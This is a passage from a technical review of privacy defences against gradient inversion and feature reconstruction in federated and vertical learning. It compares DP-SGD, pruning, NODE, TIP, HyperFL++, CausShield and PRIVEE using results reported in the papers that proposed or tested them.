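Fake gradients and perpendicular noise are designed to make known attacks fail. Differential privacy instead limits what any attacker can learn about a single record, even if the attacker knows the method and all the other records. This requires noise of a fixed size that doesn't depend on the private data, and it can greatly reduce accuracy.

### Clipping and noise

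The standard method for deep networks is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. At each step, a client does the following:

1. It computes the gradient of every record in the batch separately.
2. It shortens any gradient longer than a fixed length C to that length, which is called clipping. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8).
3. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σC to every entry of the sum.
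4. It divides by the batch size and uploads the result.

After clipping, one record can change the sum by at most C, so noise in proportion to C can hide the change. The guarantee is that, for any set of possible uploads,

P(upload with the record) ≤ e^ε · P(upload without the record) + δ

and the same with the two sides exchanged. The factor e^ε is about 2.7 for ε = 1, 55 for ε = 4 and 22,000 for ε = 10.

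The protection this gives depends on how hard the secret was to guess beforehand. Suppose an attacker has a one-in-a-billion chance of guessing a photo without seeing the upload. With ε = 4, the upload raises that chance to at most 55 in a billion, plus δ. But if the attacker wants a yes-or-no label and starts with a 50% chance of guessing it, the same ε allows a success rate of up to 98%. A setting that prevents attackers from recovering images may therefore leave labels exposed.

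The guarantee also doesn't hide facts about the whole dataset, such as the share of fraud cases. Each upload weakens the guarantee, so a client has to track the total ε across training. It protects against the server only if clients add the noise before uploading.

Summing over more records helps accuracy because the noise doesn't have to grow with the batch. If a batch has 1,600 records instead of 16, the noise in the average is a hundredth as large. Secure aggregation extends this to many clients, who can each add a small part of the noise. If the server can read a client's messages separately, that client has to add all of the noise itself.

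Accuracy can fall severely in that case. *A Novel Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared its HyperFL++ design with three methods that add noise for differential privacy at ε = 4. Two of these, CENTAUR and PPSGD, also let each client keep a personal part of the model. The comparison used the attack from *Inverting Gradients* on single images.

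| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy, 20 clients | CIFAR-10 accuracy, 100 clients | EMNIST accuracy, 20 clients | CIFAR-10 PSNR | EMNIST PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 70.0% | 76.2% | 72.8% | 16.2 | 32.6 |
| DP-FedAvg | 29.1% | 32.0% | 35.1% | 7.9 | 7.7 |
| CENTAUR | 50.9% | 51.9% | 68.8% | 9.8 | 9.5 |
| PPSGD | 52.2% | 53.9% | 71.2% | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| HyperFL++ | 71.8% | 74.8% | 78.2% | 8.3 | 8.9 |

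Adding noise stopped the attack in every case, but it lowered accuracy by anywhere from 1.6 points (PPSGD on handwritten characters) to 44 points (DP-FedAvg on photos).

Many studies use much less noise and still label it differential privacy. In Ren and Zhang's tests on CIFAR-10, DP-SGD reduced accuracy from 91.2% to 87.1% with σ = 0.001 and to 85.1% with σ = 0.004. If σ has the same meaning as in the steps above, ε would exceed 30,000 for a single step, even at σ = 0.004. The noise may still disrupt an attack, but the formal guarantee would be practically worthless.

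### Pruning and compression

Clients often compress their gradients to save bandwidth. Pruning keeps only the entries largest in magnitude, so keeping half of (0.9, −0.5, 0.2, −0.1) gives (0.9, −0.5, 0, 0). Quantisation rounds the entries to a few levels. Both methods discard information, so they seem to improve privacy with no further loss of accuracy.

A client that prunes 90% of a ResNet-18's gradient still uploads about 1.1 million exact values, far more than the 49,152 unknown pixel values in a batch of 16 CIFAR-10 images. The attacker can see which entries are zero and match only the others.

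Ren and Zhang tested 90% pruning against several attacks, measuring the structural similarity between the reconstructed and original images. Pruning lowered the similarity from 0.47 to 0.04 for the attack from *Inverting Gradients*, but only from 0.99 to 0.85 for CI-Net, a stronger attack that uses a generative network. It also reduced accuracy by 1.6 points. Testing only the older attack would have made pruning look like an effective defence.

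Neither of these attacks was designed for pruned gradients. *Learning to Invert* showed that an attacker can adapt by training its network on pruned gradients, so that it learns to use what the defence leaves intact. *Gradient Obfuscation Gives a False Sense of Security in Federated Learning* (2022) reached a similar conclusion for quantised, pruned and noisy gradients, and argued that privacy should not be treated as a by-product of compression.

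Soteria masks the entries of one fully connected layer that reveal the most about the input. In Ren and Zhang's tests, it lengthened a training epoch from 84 seconds to 9,349. On chest X-rays, it gave no protection against CI-Net. The reconstructed images had a similarity of 0.96 to the originals, compared with 0.95 when the gradients were unprotected.

An attacker can train on gradients with DP-SGD noise in the same way, but the differential privacy guarantee already accounts for such attacks. Pruning has no such guarantee, so any new attack can overturn earlier findings that it protects the training data.

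### Perpendicular noise in practice

NODE, which adds noise at right angles to the gradient, defended against CI-Net much better than pruning did. The cosine between the true and uploaded gradients sets the strength of the defence. In the test, three simulated clients trained a ResNet-18 with sigmoid activations on CIFAR-10, taking one step per round on batches of 16.

| Cosine | Length of noise relative to gradient | Accuracy | Similarity under CI-Net |
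|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0 | 91.2% | 0.99 |
| 0.7 | 1.0 | 91.2% | 0.96 |
| 0.3 | 3.2 | 90.7% | 0.56 |
| 0.2 | 4.9 | 90.3% | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 89.3% | 0.08 |

On chest X-rays, a cosine of 0.1 lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 89.3% and the similarity from 0.95 to 0.06. An epoch on CIFAR-10 took 22% longer than without a defence.

Making the noise perpendicular to the gradient probably contributes little to these results, because in a space with 11 million dimensions any independent random noise is already almost perpendicular to it, with a typical cosine of about 0.0003. NODE differs from DP-SGD in that its noise shrinks along with the gradient. Ordinary noise scaled the same way might do equally well, but the comparison doesn't include it.

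This scaling also undermines the paper's claim that NODE has the same differential privacy as DP-SGD. In the earlier example, the gradient (3, 4) became the upload (−5, 10). The server can multiply the upload's length by the cosine, which it knows, to get the gradient's exact length, 5. It can also test guesses, because the dot product of the upload with the true gradient must equal that gradient's squared length, 25. The dot product is 25 for (3, 4) but only 10 for (4, 3). Differential privacy would require the upload to remain plausible under both gradients, but the server can rule out (4, 3) with certainty, so it could check whether a suspected batch is the real one.

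A manipulating server could also remove much of the noise by averaging. At a cosine of 0.1, the noise is ten times as long as the gradient. If the server keeps the model fixed, as in CAFE's main tests, and receives the gradient of the same batch 100 times, averaging reduces the noise to about the gradient's length, which raises the cosine to 0.7. CI-Net still recovered the images almost completely at that level. Ren and Zhang did not test an attack adapted to NODE.

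### Noise in selected channels

In *TIP*, Wang and Su (2026) try to add noise only where it most hinders the attacker. After normal training, each client takes one image per class and uses Grad-CAM, a method for explaining image models, to score the channels of each convolutional layer by their influence on the prediction. The client then adds noise to the top 10% of channels, but only to the high-frequency part of their weights. They reason that fine details help an attacker rebuild an image, while coarse patterns are enough to classify it.

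Wang and Su used ten images from each dataset to test two attacks, the one from *Inverting Gradients* and GIFD, which uses an image generator. The scores are in decibels.

| Dataset and attack | No protection | Noise in all channels | TIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, *Inverting Gradients* | 14.6 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| CIFAR-10, GIFD | 20.4 | 10.3 | 11.2 |
| CIFAR-100, GIFD | 21.4 | 9.4 | 10.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet, GIFD | 14.3 | 8.7 | 9.1 |

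TIP protects slightly less than ordinary noise by this measure. Its advantage should be accuracy, which the paper plots without giving numbers. In the plot, TIP is more accurate than ordinary noise on CIFAR-10, and according to the abstract, its accuracy is comparable to that of unprotected training.

TIP also selects frequencies less precisely than its description suggests. Most weights in a ResNet-18 form 3 × 3 kernels, which have only nine frequency components. With the paper's radius of 0.5, the pseudocode as printed leaves at most one of the nine without noise. TIP is therefore nearly the same as adding ordinary noise to a tenth of the channels.

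The other channels go to the server unchanged, so an attacker there could ignore the noisy ones. Du and colleagues recovered an image from 2.3% of GoogLeNet's parameters, so the remaining channels might well be enough. The attacker would first have to find the noisy channels, perhaps by running Grad-CAM on its own images. Wang and Su don't test this attack. They set the noise with a formula from differential privacy and ε = 5, but the formula assumes noise in every entry. They also apply this ε separately in each round, and an average client takes part in 100 of their 1,000 rounds.

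### Sharing a hypernetwork

In HyperFL++, each client splits its model into a feature extractor and a classifier, and keeps the classifier to itself. A second network, the hypernetwork, generates the extractor's weights from a private list of numbers. The server receives and averages only the hypernetwork's parameters. Guo and colleagues argue that gradient matching becomes practically impossible because the server has neither the private numbers nor the classifier.

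The private numbers may protect less than they seem to. The hypernetwork's last layer is fully connected, so each of its weight gradients is an input multiplied by the loss's sensitivity to an output. The outputs are the extractor's weights, so these sensitivities are the extractor's gradient. If the inputs are (2, 1) and the extractor's gradient is (0.9, −0.5), one training step produces the rows (1.8, −1.0) and (0.9, −0.5). Both rows point in the direction of the extractor's gradient, which is all that *Inverting Gradients* uses. From the ratio between the rows, the server can also recover the layer's inputs up to a common factor, and therefore the extractor's weights up to the same factor.

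The classifier stays secret, but for each record it affects the extractor's gradient only through one sensitivity per feature. An attacker could treat these sensitivities as extra unknowns, much as Deep Leakage from Gradients treats the label.

HyperFL++ compresses the hypernetwork from 6.9 million parameters to about 85,000 on CIFAR-10, so the server no longer receives whole rows and instead receives only certain products of the extractor's gradient with known numbers. This was done to save bandwidth, but it may also add protection. The experiments can't show whether it does, because the standard attack already failed against the uncompressed version, at 8.4 decibels. In their theoretical analysis, Guo and colleagues consider an attacker who knows the design, but they don't run such an attack.

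HyperFL++ should also be compared with an unprotected personalised system, because most of each client's data came from a few classes, which favours any method with a personal classifier. One such system, pFedHN-PC, reached 72.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients and 78.2% with 100. HyperFL++ scored 0.7 and 3.4 points lower. It needed about twice the computation per round but reached the target accuracy in 42 rounds, compared with 123 for ordinary federated averaging.

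### Sending part of an embedding

In vertical learning, a defence against the label party usually has to change the embeddings instead of the parameter gradients. Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CausShield*, try to keep only the part of an embedding that helps with the task. For every image, the feature party makes a copy with different colours but the same shapes and brightness. It then trains a copy of its bottom model to meet two conditions:

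- Each entry of the embedding should respond in the same way to the original and the recoloured image.
- Different entries should be uncorrelated, so that they don't repeat the same information.

The party minimises ½‖C − I‖², where Cᵢⱼ is the correlation between entry i for the originals and entry j for the recoloured images, and I is the identity matrix. A further step enriches the entries that contribute least, and neither step requires labels.

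The main attack in the tests was URVFL, in which the label party sends false gradients. With the defence, the mean squared error of the images recovered from CIFAR-10 was 0.069, or about 11 decibels, compared with 0.017 without it. The defence reduced accuracy from 71.8% to 69.2% on CIFAR-10, from 63.3% to 58.5% on ImageNet and from 62.2% to 56.9% on CIFAR-100. The loss of about five points on the two harder datasets is too large to call "almost negligible", which is how the paper describes the loss on CIFAR-10. Ordinary noise reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 much further, to 38.8%, probably because each embedding belongs to one record, so the noise can't be spread over a batch.

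InvL-DNP, another of the defences tested, adds noise adapted to each input. At its weakest setting on CIFAR-10, it kept accuracy at 70.8% with a reconstruction error of 0.029. This exceeds the 0.025 that Jiang and colleagues require for a successful defence, although they describe the setting as inadequate. CausShield gives stronger protection on CIFAR-10 but reduces accuracy more. On ImageNet, InvL-DNP's weakest setting did not meet the requirement.

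As the recoloured copies show, CausShield's training treats colour as private and removes it while preserving shape. In a face photo or an X-ray, however, the shape may be what identifies the person. The method also has no obvious equivalent for a table of purchases and refunds. An attacker who knew about the defence could train their own encoder and decoder on embeddings processed in the same way. The main experiments don't include this attack.

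### Disguising the prediction scores

*PRIVEE* (Madabushi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) protects the scores that a vertical system releases after training, one per class for each customer. A label party that knows the model can search for hidden features that would produce those scores. PRIVEE has a trusted coordinator alter the scores but keep their order, so the predicted class never changes and the measured accuracy loss is zero.

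In its simplest form, PRIVEE replaces a score c with c(1 + uσ), where u is a random number between 0 and 1. With three classes, u comes from the bottom third of this range for the lowest score and from the top third for the highest. At σ = 4.8, the scores (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) might become about (2.90, 1.02, 0.20).

One attack, GRN, trains a network to generate features that fit the scores. On MNIST, PRIVEE raised GRN's mean squared error from 0.06 to 19.1. A plain grey picture has an error of at most 0.25 on the usual pixel scale, so an error of 19.1 shows that the unusual scale of the scores made the attack fail. It does not show that the scores contain no information.

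An attacker who knows the method can undo most of the scaling. In the example, the highest score had a u between 2/3 and 1, so the original score must lie between 2.90/5.8 = 0.50 and 2.90/4.2 = 0.69. The ranges for u get narrower as the number of classes grows. With 100 classes and the same σ, the attacker can determine the highest score to within 1% and every other score to within 5%. Madabushi and colleagues derive such ranges but emphasise that infinitely many original scores fit each release, which is true of any range, however narrow.

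The paper acknowledges that repeated queries about the same customer weaken the protection, and leaves defences against adaptive queries to future work. Its results are also inconsistent, with one table giving an error of 18.1 and another 5.5 for 25 clients and the same setting on MNIST. Even with no loss of accuracy, the defence can make the model less useful to a bank that sets prices by the probability of default, since the bank needs the probability itself, not just the most likely class.

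### Benchmarks and an overall comparison

Each of these papers uses its own attacks and settings. *VFLAIR* (Zou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) is a common benchmark for vertical learning with 11 attacks and 8 defences, including noise, pruning, disguised labels and penalties on the information in embeddings. It doesn't include CAFE, and its two feature reconstruction attacks work from model outputs, so it doesn't test defences for uploaded parameter gradients.

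To rank defences, VFLAIR combines the attack's performance A with the model's accuracy M, where M₀ is the accuracy without a defence:

score = 1 / (1 + √((1 − β)A² + β(M − M₀)²))

A perfect defence scores 1, and β = 0.5 gives both goals equal weight. With this weighting, a defence that leaves the attack at 30% and lowers accuracy by 2 points scores 0.82. One that leaves the attack at 10% but lowers accuracy by 28 points scores 0.83, although few companies would accept such a model.

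The score's baseline for a failed attack is also zero, but guessing usually does better than that. For feature reconstruction, A is 1 minus the mean squared error, so a grey picture counts as at least 75% success, and a defence that leaves the attacker able only to guess grey scores at most 0.65. The overall ranking gives equal weight to label inference, feature reconstruction and two types of backdoor attack, so half of it doesn't measure privacy. For someone worried about stolen records, the scores for the relevant attack type are more useful.

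Zou and colleagues also measured how encryption affects boosted trees. Unlike noise, it didn't change accuracy, but it increased training time from 366 to 881 seconds on credit data and from 69 to 1,194 seconds on another dataset.

The table compares the defences using results from the papers that proposed them or from rival papers. Accuracy changes are in percentage points and were measured on different models, so they are only a rough guide.

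| Defence | What it hides | From whom | Change in accuracy | Tested against an attacker aware of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-FedAvg, ε = 4 | Any one record's effect on the upload | Server | −41 to −44 (CIFAR-10) | Not in these tests, but the guarantee covers such attackers |
| Pruning 90% | Small gradient entries | Server | −1.6 (CIFAR-10) | Not in these tests; earlier work did so successfully |
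| NODE, cosine 0.1 | The gradient's direction | Server | −1.9 (CIFAR-10 and X-rays) | No |
| TIP | A tenth of the channels | Server | No figures | No |
| HyperFL++ | The extractor's gradient and the classifier | Server | +1.8 to −1.5 (CIFAR-10) | In theory only |
| CausShield | Colour and other details in embeddings | Label party | −2.6 (CIFAR-10) to −5.3 (CIFAR-100) | No |
| PRIVEE | The exact prediction scores | Label party | 0 | In theory only, for repeated queries |
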